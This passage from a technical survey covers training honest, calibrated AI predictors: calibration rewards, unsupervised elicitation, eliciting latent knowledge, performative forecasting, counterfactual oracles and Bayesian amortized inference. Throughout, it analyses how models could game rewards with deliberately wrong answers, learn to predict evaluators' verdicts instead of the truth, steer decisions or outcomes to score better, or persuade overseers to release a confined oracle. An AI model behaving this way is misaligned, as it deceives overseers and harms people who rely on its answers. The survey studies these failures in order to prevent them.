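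Without the correctness term, the Brier score alone would give a calibrated model an expected reward of −*p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that its answer is right. This reward is highest when *p* is 0 or 1, so a model unsure of the answer could get a perfect score by giving one it knew to be wrong and stating a confidence of zero. It could do this because it chooses the answer whose correctness it is forecasting. Log loss causes the same problem even with the correctness term, because its penalty for uncertainty can exceed the reward of 1 for being right.

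| Probability that the answer is right | Correctness and Brier score | Brier score alone | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.09 | −0.21 | −0.31 |
| 0.6 | 0.36 | −0.24 | −0.07 |
| 0.9 | 0.81 | −0.09 | 0.57 |

With log loss, a deliberately wrong answer scores better than a sincere one that has less than a 65% chance of being right. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods that reward only calibration could also encourage deliberately wrong answers, especially in larger models.

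In their main experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a dataset whose questions require facts from more than one paragraph. They removed one or both of the relevant paragraphs from two thirds of the questions so that the model would often have good reason to be unsure. They measured calibration error, the average gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that were right.

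A model trained on correctness alone was right 63.0% of the time and had a calibration error of 0.37. An equally accurate model that claimed certainty about every answer would have the same error. The trained model's confidence scores also did no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones. Adding the Brier term to the reward reduced the calibration error to 0.03, with an accuracy of 62.1%. Prompting the correctness-trained model to reason about its uncertainty reduced the error only to 0.34, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

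The results were weaker on six datasets that the models had not trained on. The average calibration error was 0.40 before any reinforcement learning, 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the Brier term, which is still large for a system that is supposed to estimate risks. On unfamiliar questions, the model's confidences in mutually exclusive answers also added up to more than 1, which valid probabilities cannot do. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward and adds a signal about confidence in the reasoning, aiming to improve calibration without losing much accuracy.

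The confidence in these experiments is also the probability that an answer matches the answer key, which differs slightly from the probability that it is true. On HotpotQA, an answer counted as correct only if it matched the stored text exactly. A well-calibrated model would therefore assign lower confidence to a true answer that the key was likely to word differently. This difference is harmless in a trivia dataset but serious when the key contains people's mistaken judgements.

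### Agreement among a model's own answers

Many questions have no reliable answer key, so some researchers have tried using logical consistency instead. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a model that distinguishes truth from falsehood should treat them in opposite ways. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues used this idea in Contrast-Consistent Search. The method appends "yes" and then "no" to the same question, records the network's internal activations for each version, and looks for a direction in those activations along which the two versions get opposite and confident scores. Finding the direction requires no labels, but someone still has to work out which end means "true".

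Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, apply consistency to a whole set of answers. Their algorithm, Internal Coherence Maximization, searches for the set of labels *D* with the highest value of

*U*(*D*) = *α* · *P*(*D*) − *I*(*D*).

To compute *P*(*D*), the algorithm hides one label at a time, uses the pretrained model to estimate that label's probability given all the others, and adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. *I*(*D*) counts logical contradictions, such as two different answers to the same sum that are both labeled "true". The constant *α* sets their relative weight. Without *I*(*D*), the algorithm could score well by giving every example the same label, which would make each label easy to predict from the rest.

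The search starts with about eight random labels. At each step, it picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if *U* increases, and occasionally if *U* decreases, so that early mistakes don't become permanent. Developers then fine-tune the model on the finished labels.

The method worked better than Wen and colleagues expected. It matched training on the correct labels in judging solutions to school mathematics problems and in identifying common misconceptions. It was 80% accurate at deciding which of two blog posts a man wrote, compared with 60% for human annotators. Because the results looked suspiciously good, the team repeated the search on a copy of the data without the labels, and one co-author replicated the findings with separate code.

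*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theoretical explanation. It defines coherence as the joint probability that the pretrained model assigns to its own answers, and argues that maximising it is a form of regularisation that favours answers that are simple relative to the pretrained model. The paper considers this model the best prior available in practice. Reliance on this prior may explain the method's weakness as well as its success, since the pretrained model learned from what people write, and a popular error can be as coherent as the truth. The result on common misconceptions suggests that the method need not favour such errors, but it comes from only one benchmark.

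Coherence also doesn't specify which concept the algorithm should find. Wen and colleagues showed this with a dataset of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The model had no information about this preference, and the algorithm did no better than chance.

In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested a more worrying case, in which the data contain a pattern more noticeable than truth. In one test, they paired right and wrong solutions to mathematics problems and added a character who agreed with one of them at random. In another, they used political claims that could be sorted by either accuracy or political leaning. Most methods found the more noticeable pattern even when the prompt specified the other one. The methods also did worse when nearly all the training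 examples had the same correct label, and when the data included political value judgements with no agreed answer.

No method that Canavan and colleagues tested performed reliably on any of these problems, and combining several methods only partly helped. They didn't run the full coherence search, but they included a related method that needs less compute and that earlier work had found about as accurate. The failures matter because developers would use these methods where they have no labels that would show whether the model had learned the wrong concept.

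### Which of these rewards favour influence?

An answer key written before training passes the checklist for training objectives, even with GRPO, one of the policy-gradient methods that Treutlein and Hudson warn about. The model's answers cannot change the key, so the model has no influence to exploit.

Damani and colleagues' reward passes for the same reason, even though the model affects whether its own answer is right. It does this only by choosing an answer, which changes nothing outside the training run, and the correctness term ensures that the model never raises its reward by choosing a wrong one.

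Wei and colleagues had a language model compare each answer with the reference, because a simple rule-based check had produced a model that abstained on nearly every question and got almost none right. But a language model reads the whole answer, so the wording might sway its verdict, and training would then favour wording that did. To check for this, they had three different language models grade the final system, and its truthfulness scores were similar, between 35.6 and 39.7. This is some evidence that the system hadn't merely learned what one judge favours, although language models may share the same biases.

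Internal Coherence Maximization uses no outside judge. The model's own probabilities determine the labels for a fixed set of examples, and the score does not depend on what people do after reading the labels, so the method does not reward influencing the world. Wen and colleagues also used such labels to train a reward model, then used that model to train a chat assistant by reinforcement learning. The assistant learned to write responses that the reward model rated as more helpful, harmless and honest, so it was again trained to win approval, this time from a model instead of human raters.

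Human ratings fail the checklist because the model's answer can change the rater's mind. Canavan and colleagues cite evidence that training on these ratings can make models more convincing without making them more accurate. Raters who recorded their own answers before seeing the model's would avoid this problem, since they would in effect be writing an answer key, but they could still be wrong.

### Reporting the truth or predicting the verdict

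Suppose software engineers label thousands of short programs as correct or faulty, and every label is right. Developers train a model on these labels and then ask it about a program with a flaw too subtle for the engineers to find. Friedl and colleagues use this example to show that the training data fit two ways of answering. The model could report whether the program is correct, or it could predict what an engineer would say about it. Both give the right answer for every program in the training set, but only the first would call the program with the subtle flaw faulty.

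Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this problem in 2021 and called it eliciting latent knowledge. The knowledge is latent because the people asking cannot observe the fact, though the model may have good evidence about it. Sometimes the model has more data. In other cases the people and the model have the same data but only the model can interpret it, as when a drone streams laser measurements to an operator who cannot read them. The task is to train a model to report what it knows in such cases, rather than what a person would believe.

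Friedl and colleagues use the term "evaluation simulator" for a system that predicts the verdict. Such a system needs no intent to deceive and need not affect the verdict. If the engineers wrote their labels years earlier, the simulator cannot influence them, and training does not reward it for influence. It can still report to people that a dangerous program is safe, so an objective that does not reward influence is not enough to produce an honest predictor.

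Scoring rules alone don't solve the problem, because they require the true outcome, which is missing here. Friedl and colleagues add that a scoring rule gives a forecaster a reason to be honest when its answers are scored, but developers want a system that stays honest in ordinary use, without scoring.

### The impossibility result

The formal argument uses a causal influence diagram, a graph whose arrows show how facts about the world, the system's answer and the reward affect one another. If the developers cannot observe *Y*, the graph has no arrow from *Y* to the reward, so the reward can depend only on an evaluator's best guess about *Y*. A system is *robustly capable* if it gives the answers that earn the most reward under every relevant change in the environment. The results apply to systems that only answer questions as well as to agents, and Friedl and colleagues mention Scientist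 AI by name.

One theorem supports rewarding truth. If the system is capable enough and its observations leave no real uncertainty about the value of *Y*, its honest answers are exactly its true ones. The theorem holds for almost all environments in which the best answer depends on the state of the world and the answer affects only the reward. The requirement that observations settle *Y* rules out most forecasting.

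The next result is that, under the same conditions on the environment, every robustly capable system becomes an evaluation simulator if the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training. For example, suppose a certain kind of program is faulty 80% of the time, but engineers approve it 90% of the time because the fault is hard to see. A system is rewarded 90% of the time if it answers "correct" and 10% of the time if it answers "faulty". Answering "correct" is dishonest if the system knows about the fault.

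Random mistakes do much less damage. If engineers always recognised the fault but accidentally recorded the wrong verdict 10% of the time, "faulty" would be the better answer for 74% of these programs, and answering honestly would still bring the higher reward.

The main theorem removes even the mistakes. It assumes that the evaluator is always right during training, that it would be wrong in some situation outside training, and that the training method is indifferent between systems that are robustly capable on the training data. Indifferent means that, as far as the developers know, training could produce any of them. The theorem's conclusion is that training may then produce an evaluation simulator instead of an honest system. The proof is short:

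1. Consider two goals. One is to give the answer most likely to be true, and the other is to match the evaluator's verdict.
2. The evaluator is always right during training, so both goals recommend the same answers there.
3. A system that pursues the second goal everywhere therefore gets a perfect training score, and an indifferent method could produce it.
4. In the situation where the evaluator is wrong, this system gives the wrong answer even though it has the information to give the right one.

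Friedl and colleagues define honesty using a single best guess, but the argument also applies to probabilities. If the verdict and the truth always agree during training, a model that outputs the probability of the verdict gets the same log loss as one that outputs the probability of the truth. No proper scoring rule can distinguish the two models, and neither can more data from the same situations.

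The proof assumes that the system and its developers divide the world into the same variables and that each question clearly refers to one of them. An advanced system might use concepts that don't correspond to human ones, so it would be unclear what counts as an honest answer. The problem would probably be harder without these assumptions.

### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem shows that good feedback cannot guarantee honesty, but it does not show how often training would produce a simulator. The result depends mainly on the assumption of indifference, and developers could try to make that assumption false in several ways.

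One approach is to train on situations in which the evaluator would normally be wrong. Developers could plant subtle faults in programs that an engineer reading the code would miss. The developers would know the right label, so a model that predicted the engineer's verdict would lose reward. This eliminates models that simulate that particular engineer, but a model might still learn to predict what the developers know, and the theorem applies again where the developers don't know the answer.

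Developers could also look inside the network. The impossibility result covers methods that judge a system only by its behaviour, and a simulator may work differently inside from an honest system even if the two give identical answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest providing feedback during training with interpretability methods, which try to work out what a network's internal activations represent. Contrast-Consistent Search, an early attempt to find truth in those activations, tended to find other patterns, which shows how difficult this is. Canavan and colleagues list human beliefs among the features that might be more prominent in a model than truth, and a method that found human beliefs instead would select the simulator.

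Real training methods find some solutions more easily than others. A bias toward simplicity might favour honesty, since predicting an engineer's verdict requires a model of the engineer as well as of the program. But a network pretrained on human text already has a good model of what engineers write, so it might need less additional learning to predict the verdict than to answer honestly. Developers would need evidence about which effect is stronger before relying on either.

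Bengio and colleagues try to remove the ambiguity from the data. Their format would record "an engineer said that this program is correct" as a communication act and treat "this program is correct" as a separate latent statement, so the Predictor has to answer two different questions. They acknowledge that the latent statement must get its intended meaning from the wider pattern of evidence, because wording alone doesn't provide it.

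## How can a forecaster be trained on events that its own forecasts may change?

One difficulty of eliciting latent knowledge is that true labels may never be available, for example when engineers never find a subtle fault in a program. Forecasting avoids this because the event eventually provides the label, as an election does for a forecast of its winner. But if people act on a forecast before the event, the label can depend on the forecast, and training may then reward the model for influencing the outcome. The simplest way to avoid this is to train on events that are already over.

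### Training on settled questions

Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, collected 10,000 settled yes-or-no questions from Polymarket, a website where people bet on events. For each question, they picked a random date while betting was open and gave a language model news headlines from before that date. The 14-billion-parameter model reasoned in writing and stated a probability *p* that the answer would be yes. Its reward was −(*p* − *y*)², the negative of the Brier score, where *y* is 1 if the answer was yes and 0 if it was no. In a second experiment, they added 100,000 automatically generated questions. The model saw the questions in chronological order, and only once each, because on a second pass it would have memorised the outcomes.

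They then tested it on 1,265 later questions, combining seven answers to each. Lower numbers are better in both columns.

| Forecaster | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| The model before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| The model after training | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket prices | 0.151 | 0.043 |

The trained model did better than o1, a 2024 model probably at least ten times larger. But the traders still led the trained model by 0.039, more than the 0.025 it had gained from training. In a simulation that placed a one-share bet on every question, the trained model made $52 and o1 made $39, so the trained model's forecasts contained some information that the prices lacked. The simulated bets could not move the prices, but large real bets might.

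This method meets the checklist for training objectives because the stored outcomes were fixed before training, so the forecasts could not change them. It does so even though it is reinforcement learning, which people often associate with agents that learn to change their surroundings.

Training with a proper scoring rule can still push a model towards forecasts that are too extreme. Standard GRPO divides the rewards in each group of answers by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a 10% chance and a group contains two forecasts, 0 and 0.1. If the event doesn't happen, the forecast of 0 scores better by 0.01. If it does, the forecast of 0.1 scores better by 0.19, so it has the better average score. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these two differences equal in size, so training moves the model towards the forecast of 0, which scores better nine times out of ten. With this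 division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, and some were exactly 0 or 1. Without it, 7.9% were below 10% or above 90%.

Yes-or-no questions also make noisy training data, because a model that reasons badly is still right about half the time. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future* (2025), Chandak, Goel and colleagues therefore used language models to turn about 248,000 news articles into about 52,000 open-ended questions, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister by a certain date. They first tried the reward that Damani and colleagues had used, which gives an honest answer with probability *p* of being right an expected reward of *p*², or only 0.0025 for a guess with a 5% chance. About 40% of the time, the model answered "Unknown" with almost no confidence, which lost it very little expected reward. Adding a point for each correct answer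 raised the expected reward for such a guess to 0.0525, and the share of "Unknown" answers fell to about 4%. The extra point does not depend on the stated confidence, so the model still has the same incentive to state it honestly.

The resulting 8-billion-parameter model had a better Brier score than GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger open model from OpenAI, on 302 questions about events between May and August 2025, although some larger models gave the right answer more often. Its calibration also improved on factual and scientific questions unrelated to forecasting. This is encouraging for a general predictor, which would have to answer many questions that no future event will settle.

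### Leaked answers

When a question's outcome is already known, the answer can leak into training. A model trained on leaked answers learns to recognise them instead of weighing evidence. It also learns to give forecasts near 0 or 1, because such certainty is correct when the outcome is known. Leaks in the test questions make a poor forecaster look good.

Chandak and colleagues found that over 40% of the questions they had selected contained the answer, even though they had told the question-writing model to avoid this. Training on 30,000 unfiltered questions made their model worse at forecasting. Search engines can also reveal answers, because publishers update old articles and later events affect the ranking of results. The team instead used archived news articles from at least a month before each question's resolution date.

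The choice of questions can also reveal the outcome. Suppose a question is whether a minister will resign by December, and a researcher collects settled questions in June. If this question is among them, the minister has almost certainly resigned, since otherwise it would still be open. Turtel and colleagues therefore tested their model only on questions originally scheduled to close before they built the dataset.

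In their survey *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction*, Xu et al. (2026) warn that settled questions may appear in a model's pretraining text. *Do Your Own Research* (2026) avoids this by training its model, which searches for its own evidence, only on Polymarket questions with forecast dates and outcomes later than the model's release. It also leaves out questions on which the market price was already below 10% or above 90%. The training run used about 2,100 questions, and a newer base model would need a fresh set.

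*FutureWorld* (2026) trains a model on events that have not happened yet. Its system generates about 2,000 questions a day, stores the model's predictions, and computes the rewards once the outcomes are known. The outcomes can't leak to the model because they don't exist when it makes its predictions. This delay is harmless as long as nobody acts on the predictions before the outcomes occur. If people did, this trial-and-error training could reward the model for influencing the outcomes.

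Developers can also avoid waiting for outcomes by using the market price as the label. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) reports that small models trained this way on 512 questions forecast better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a larger model with more recent training data. A price is less noisy than a single outcome, but it records what traders believe. A model trained on prices therefore learns to predict those beliefs, much as a model trained on engineers' verdicts may learn to predict what the engineers will say. Published forecasts can also move a price within minutes.

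Training a model on questions whose outcomes are already known does not determine how it behaves once people read its forecasts. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists the risk that a model trained only on historical data might still choose forecasts for their effects after deployment, if its training happened to generalise that way. Even if it does not, that data contains no examples of how the world responds to this model's forecasts, so the forecasts will mostly describe what would happen without them.

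### Scoring only the forecasts that nobody reads

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) proposes making this kind of answer the explicit target. It assumes a worst case in which the system is superintelligent, acts only to maximize its reward, and could give at least one answer that would persuade people to release it from confinement. The proposed "counterfactual oracle" has no incentive to give such an answer.

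On a small, random fraction of occasions, an automatic system hides the oracle's answer from everyone. Armstrong and O'Rourke call this an erasure. The automatic system then waits for the event and scores the answer with a proper scoring rule. On all other occasions the oracle gets a reward of zero and shuts down, and only then do people read what it said. If *F* is the quantity to be predicted, *o* the answer, *S* the scoring rule and *E* an erasure, the expected reward is

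P(*E*) × 𝔼[*S*(*F*, *o*) | *E*].

The oracle cannot change the first factor. In the second factor, *F* does not depend on *o* because nobody has read the answer. The condition for a proper scoring rule therefore holds again, and the oracle's best answer is the expected value of *F* given an erasure.

In the crowdfunding example, suppose a campaign has a 30% chance of success if the website publishes no forecast. The oracle's expected Brier loss after an erasure is (*p* − 0.3)² + 0.21, so it reports 0.3. But the website usually publishes the answer, which raises the chance to 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.38, so the forecast is accurate only if the website doesn't publish it.

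Armstrong and O'Rourke demonstrated the same effect with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the predicted figure. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that nobody read, but not on those that people did. For a company that would otherwise have made 6, the network predicted 6, and the company made 7.8 once people read the prediction. Only a prediction of 10.5 would have come true after being read.

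Critics of non-agentic predictors object that ignoring a forecast's own effect makes it less accurate, since people ask for forecasts in order to act on them. This is a fair criticism of the counterfactual oracle, whose forecasts lose more accuracy the more strongly people respond to them. During an erasure, the machine runs and uses electricity as usual, and only its answer goes unread. Some critics mistakenly think the forecast describes a world in which the machine doesn't exist.

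A warning may be more useful if it forecasts what would happen if nobody read it. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) observes that people who ask about future risks want predictions that help them prevent the predicted events. If an oracle gives a bridge a 30% chance of collapsing and the owners then repair it, the forecast was valuable even though the 30% figure is no longer accurate. The paper also proposes a variant that erases answers only inside the system's model of the world, so nobody has to hide any real answers. The quality of the forecast then depends on how well that model represents what would happen if the answer went unread.

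With real erasures, developers who hide one answer in a hundred need a million questions to get 10,000 scores. Someone must also find the correct answer to each question whose forecast was hidden. In Armstrong and O'Rourke's example, asking whether a medical treatment will work is useful only if doctors test the treatment even when the oracle's answer is hidden. After an erasure, people also must not ask a second oracle the same question, because the first could then anticipate the effects of the second one's answer. This restriction would be hard to enforce for a product with many copies and millions of users.

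Their other design, the "low-bandwidth oracle", limits what the system can say instead of what it is rewarded for. It chooses from a short list of answers that its designers consider safe, and its score depends on events after people have read the answer. The short list makes it harder for the oracle to manipulate people with a clever message, but the scoring can still reward influence. Suppose the list for the campaign contains only "yes" and "no", and backers treat these as forecasts of 1 and 0. Either answer would be right 80% of the time, so the oracle's choice would determine which result was likely.

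### Changing the scoring rule

A better scoring rule might make published forecasts honest. The usual guarantee of honesty assumes that forecasts don't affect the events they predict, and *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* notes that McCarthy stated this assumption explicitly in 1956. Oesterheld and colleagues examine what is possible without it. They assume that the forecaster knows how every possible forecast would affect the event and maximises its expected score, while the rule's designer knows only a limit on how strong the effect can be.

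For a yes-or-no event, every proper scoring rule can be built from a convex function *G*, where *G*(*p*) is the expected score of an honest forecast *p*. If *g* is the slope of *G* and the true probability is *q*, the expected score is

*S*(*p*, *q*) = *G*(*p*) + *g*(*p*)(*q* − *p*).

Now let the event respond to the forecast, so that *q* = *f*(*p*). Differentiating with respect to *p* and setting the result to zero shows that a best-scoring forecast strictly between 0 and 1 must satisfy

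*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) × *g*(*p*)/*g*′(*p*).

The left side is the error in the forecast. On the right, *f*′ is the strength of the response, which the designer cannot change, and *g*/*g*′ depends only on the scoring rule. For the Brier score, *g*/*g*′ equals *p* − ½. An exponential rule with *g*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*) makes it 1/*K* for every *p*, and the designer can make *K* as large as necessary. With *K* = 60, the forecaster no longer gains by publishing 0 or 1 for the crowdfunding campaign. Its best-scoring forecast is 0.525, and the resulting chance of success is 0.515.

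The drawback of this rule is that it penalizes a small misreport about 22,000 times as heavily when the true chance is two thirds as when it is one half. A network trained with it would learn a great deal about some probabilities and very little about others. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every rule that keeps the error similarly small has this defect. They also prove that with three or more outcomes, as in an election with three candidates, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for a given limit on influence.

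Even an accurate forecaster may have a reason to prefer one outcome. The newspaper's forecast of a bank run is self-consistent at 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. An honest forecast has an expected score of *G*(*p*), which rises with *p* under the exponential rule above, so the forecaster does best by announcing 0.9, which makes a run 90% likely. A mirror-image rule would favour 0.1. The designer's choice of rule therefore affects how likely the bank is to fail, perhaps without the designer noticing. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) constructs simple rules that discourage manipulation, in a model that also includes audits.

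### Making forecasters compete

Many forecasts affect events only by influencing a reader's decision. The reader could ask for a separate forecast for each option, which removes the forecast's effect on the event once the decision is known. But the forecaster can still influence which option the reader chooses.

Hudson illustrates the problem with an example from Othman and Sandholm. Project A succeeds with probability 0.5 and project B with probability 0.25, and a manager will choose whichever the forecaster rates more likely to succeed. The forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the chosen project's actual outcome. If it forecasts both projects honestly, the manager chooses A and the forecaster's expected score is −0.69. If it instead gives A a probability of 0.2 and forecasts B honestly, the manager chooses B and the expected score rises to −0.56. The forecaster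 gains by steering the manager to the worse project, because B's outcome is easier to predict.

Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters and scoring each by its own result minus the average result of the others, so the scores always add up to zero. A more predictable project raises every forecaster's result equally, so no forecaster gains from steering the manager towards it.

Suppose both forecasters claim a 20% chance for A. The manager chooses B, and they tie at zero. Either could do better by telling the truth. In the main version of the scheme, the manager goes by the more favourable forecast for each project, so a single honest report of 50% is enough to get A chosen. The honest forecaster would then beat its rival by an expected 0.22. Hudson proves that in every equilibrium, meaning a set of reports from which no forecaster can gain by deviating alone, the manager chooses the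 best option and receives honest forecasts for it. A further theorem shows that only zero-sum scoring can achieve this result. Forecasts for the rejected options may be less reliable.

These theorems assume that the forecasters reach an equilibrium and that all know the true probabilities. The second assumption is unrealistic for most useful questions. If one forecaster knows that B has a 25% chance while its rival believes the chance is 50%, it expects to win by 0.13 whenever the manager chooses B, so it again has a reason to steer the manager toward B. In Hudson's experiments in a toy environment, zero-sum training prevented manipulation. It also removed manipulation that models had already learned, faster than taking away the incentive alone did.

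The scheme also requires one identifiable decision. A crowdfunding campaign has thousands of potential backers, too many for a website to request a forecast for every combination of their choices. The website could instead treat its own publication of a forecast as the decision and request a forecast of the outcome for each value it might publish.

### Choosing a forecast after training

This is how Bengio and colleagues deal with the problem in the Scientist AI design, where the code around the Predictor looks for a forecast that stays correct after its own release. Formally, it looks for a value *q* that satisfies

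*q* = *Q*(*y* | *x*, do(release *q*)).

Here *Q* is the Predictor's estimate for question *y* in context *x*, and "do" marks the release of the forecast as an intervention rather than a value observed in the records. The difference matters because past forecasters presumably gave high probabilities to strong campaigns, so high forecasts would be followed by success even if no backer had read them. The Predictor has to separate the effect of the forecast from the strength of the campaign, and a hypothetical release of 0.9 must not change its estimates about anything that has already happened. To help it learn this, Bengio and colleagues suggest that developers create toy situations in which predictions change outcomes and include the results in the dataset.

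The critics' objection about accuracy therefore doesn't apply to this design. The counterfactual oracle's answer, 0.3, is only the Predictor's estimate if the website publishes nothing. The paper does not prescribe a search method. One simple method uses each estimate as the next candidate, which gives 0.3, 0.38, 0.43, 0.46 and so on towards 0.5. In the bank example, this method would lead to 0.1 or 0.9 depending on where the search began, so a careful developer would scan the whole range to find all three solutions.

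When there are several solutions, the code must choose among them by explicit, audited criteria, but the published forecast still influences events. Code that minimises the risk of a bank run would publish 0.1, and this would influence depositors just as much as if a scoring rule had favoured 0.1. With the code, however, people choose the criterion openly and are responsible for it.

When no value satisfies the equation, releasing the closest one can work badly. In the Covid-19 example, policymakers impose social distancing only if the forecast is above one half. The closest value is then about one half, which is wrong by about one half whichever way they respond. Withholding the forecast, or giving one for each policy, would be more useful. Oesterheld and colleagues point out that a continuous response always has at least one self-consistent forecast, so such cases require a sudden jump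 in people's behaviour.

The method's accuracy depends on how well the Predictor estimates people's responses, although moderate mistakes may be tolerable. If the Predictor estimated the campaign's chance as 0.25 + 0.4*p* instead of 0.2 + 0.6*p*, the code would publish about 0.42 and the true chance would be 0.45. This error of about 0.03 is less than half the 0.08 error from publishing the unread forecast.

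The consistency check is harder to apply when forecasts affect each other, because Bengio and colleagues define it for one question at a time. If two campaigns compete for the same backers, publishing a high forecast for one may reduce the other's chances. Two forecasts that would each be correct if published alone can then both be wrong when the website publishes them together. The code would have to search for a consistent pair, and a site with thousands of campaigns would need a consistent set for all of them.

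## How can a network be trained to output Bayesian posterior probabilities?

The code around the Predictor can choose a good forecast only if the Predictor's estimates are accurate. Many of those estimates concern forecasts that the website never publishes, so developers cannot score them against outcomes. The Predictor should answer such questions with the Bayesian posterior, so developers need a way to train a network to approximate probabilities that they cannot calculate.

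### Why exact posteriors are out of reach

Bayes' rule gives the posterior probability of a hypothesis *h* after seeing data *D*:

*P*(*h* | *D*) = *P*(*h*) *P*(*D* | *h*) / Σ *P*(*h*′) *P*(*D* | *h*′).

The numerator is usually easy to compute because it involves a single hypothesis, but the denominator is hard because it sums over every hypothesis *h*′. For example, there are about 4.2 × 10¹⁸ possible hypotheses about which of ten quantities directly cause which others, assuming no causal loops. A computer that checked a billion of them every second would need more than 130 years. Far more theories can be written in ordinary language.

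Statisticians often avoid the sum by using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC), which moves randomly between hypotheses and, in the long run, visits each in proportion to its posterior probability. However, each new dataset requires a new run, which may be slow. Amortized inference instead does most of the work in a single, computationally intensive round of training, whose results can be reused for many datasets.

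### Learning from simulated data

Suppose that a coin has an unknown bias, and that every bias between 0 and 1 is equally likely beforehand. After seeing some flips, a network has to state the probability that the next one lands heads. Developers can train it without calculating any posterior:

1. Draw a bias at random from the flat prior.
2. Simulate some flips of a coin with that bias, and show them to the network.
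3. Simulate one more flip, and score the network's probability for it with log loss.
4. Update the network, and start again with a new coin.

The network never sees the bias. Its expected loss is lowest when it reports the share of simulated coins with the same record that land heads next, and this share is the posterior probability. With a flat prior, every number of heads from 0 to *n* is equally likely, so any particular sequence with *k* heads has probability *k*!(*n* − *k*)!/(*n* + 1)!. Dividing the probability of that sequence followed by another head by the probability of the sequence itself gives

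*P*(heads next) = (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2).

If a coin's probability of heads is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the coin lands heads in 7 of 10 flips, the probability that the next flip lands heads is 8/12, or about 0.667. In 1.1 million simulations, each with a newly drawn coin and ten flips, about 100,000 coins would show 7 heads, and about 66,700 of those would land heads on the next flip.

The labels meet the checklist for training objectives because the simulator produces the final flip without using the network's answer. The network therefore cannot make a flip easier to predict, and nothing in training rewards influence.

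The same recipe works for any prior that developers can simulate. If *q* is the network's answer to question *x*, and *y* is the simulated label, training minimises

𝔼[−log *q*(*y* | *x*, *D*)],

averaged over simulated hypotheses, datasets and labels. Müller and colleagues call a network trained in this way a prior-data fitted network in *Transformers Can Do Bayesian Inference* (2021). A closely related method, neural posterior estimation, asks for the hidden cause instead of the next observation and minimises 𝔼[−log *q*(*h* | *D*)]. For the coin, it would return a whole curve of probabilities over possible biases, with its peak at 0.7 after 7 heads in 10.

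Both losses can be written in terms of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the expected extra log loss from reporting *Q* when the true distribution is *P*:

KL(*P* ‖ *Q*) = Σ *P*(*z*) log(*P*(*z*)/*Q*(*z*)).

Training on simulated pairs minimises the average of the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(posterior ‖ network's answer), plus a constant that the network cannot change. This divergence is zero only if the two distributions are the same. Small errors add little to the loss, so learning precise posteriors takes many simulations. For example, a network that output the observed frequency, 0.7, instead of the correct probability, 0.667, would have an expected loss only 0.0026 higher.

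### How close trained networks come

Researchers have mostly tested such networks on problems where other methods can also give the posterior. Müller and colleagues tested theirs on Gaussian processes (a family of priors over curves) and small neural networks with uncertain weights. Their networks approximated the Bayesian predictions orders of magnitude faster than the standard methods in the comparison. In *Can Transformers Learn Full Bayesian Inference In Context?*, Reuter, Rudner and colleagues (2025) trained a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, to produce samples from the posterior itself. For common statistical models such as generalized linear models, its samples on real datasets were similar in quality to those from leading MCMC and variational methods.

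*Universal priors* (2026), which studies estimation when the prior is unknown, compares a trained transformer more directly with the exact Bayesian answer. One test used sets of 2, 5 or 10 randomly generated priors, few enough to compute that answer. The exact answer still had some error because it was unknown which prior in the set applied. The transformer's distance from the exact answer was small compared with that error.

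The approximation gets worse as problems grow. In *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* (2024), a ten-layer transformer learned to predict the outputs of linear functions whose coefficients came from a mixture of clusters. It came close to the best possible Bayesian predictor in varied settings, but had more difficulty when the inputs had more dimensions or the mixture had more clusters. These problems are very simple compared with the world that Scientist AI is supposed to describe.

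The most successful practical example is TabPFN, which predicts a missing column in a table. Its developers trained it on millions of synthetic tables generated from random causal models. Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) reported in *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model* that, on classification tasks with up to 10,000 rows, TabPFN did better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest rival methods tuned for four hours. TabPFN-2.5, released later that year, handles tables of up to 50,000 rows. These results show that a network trained on an invented prior can predict real data well, but not that its probabilities are the correct posterior, because nobody knows the correct prior for real tables.

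### Variational inference and the ELBO

Variational inference starts from the real data and doesn't need simulated datasets. It chooses a distribution *q* over hypotheses and adjusts it to maximise the evidence lower bound, or ELBO:

ELBO(*q*) = 𝔼[log *P*(*D*, *h*) − log *q*(*h*)], averaged over hypotheses *h* drawn from *q*.

Here *P*(*D*, *h*) is the prior probability of *h* multiplied by the probability of the data under *h*, so the formula contains no sum over all hypotheses. A little algebra shows what maximising it achieves:

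ELBO(*q*) = log *P*(*D*) − KL(*q* ‖ posterior).

The first term, the log-probability of the data, doesn't depend on *q*. A KL divergence is never negative, so the ELBO can't exceed this term and equals it only when *q* is the posterior.

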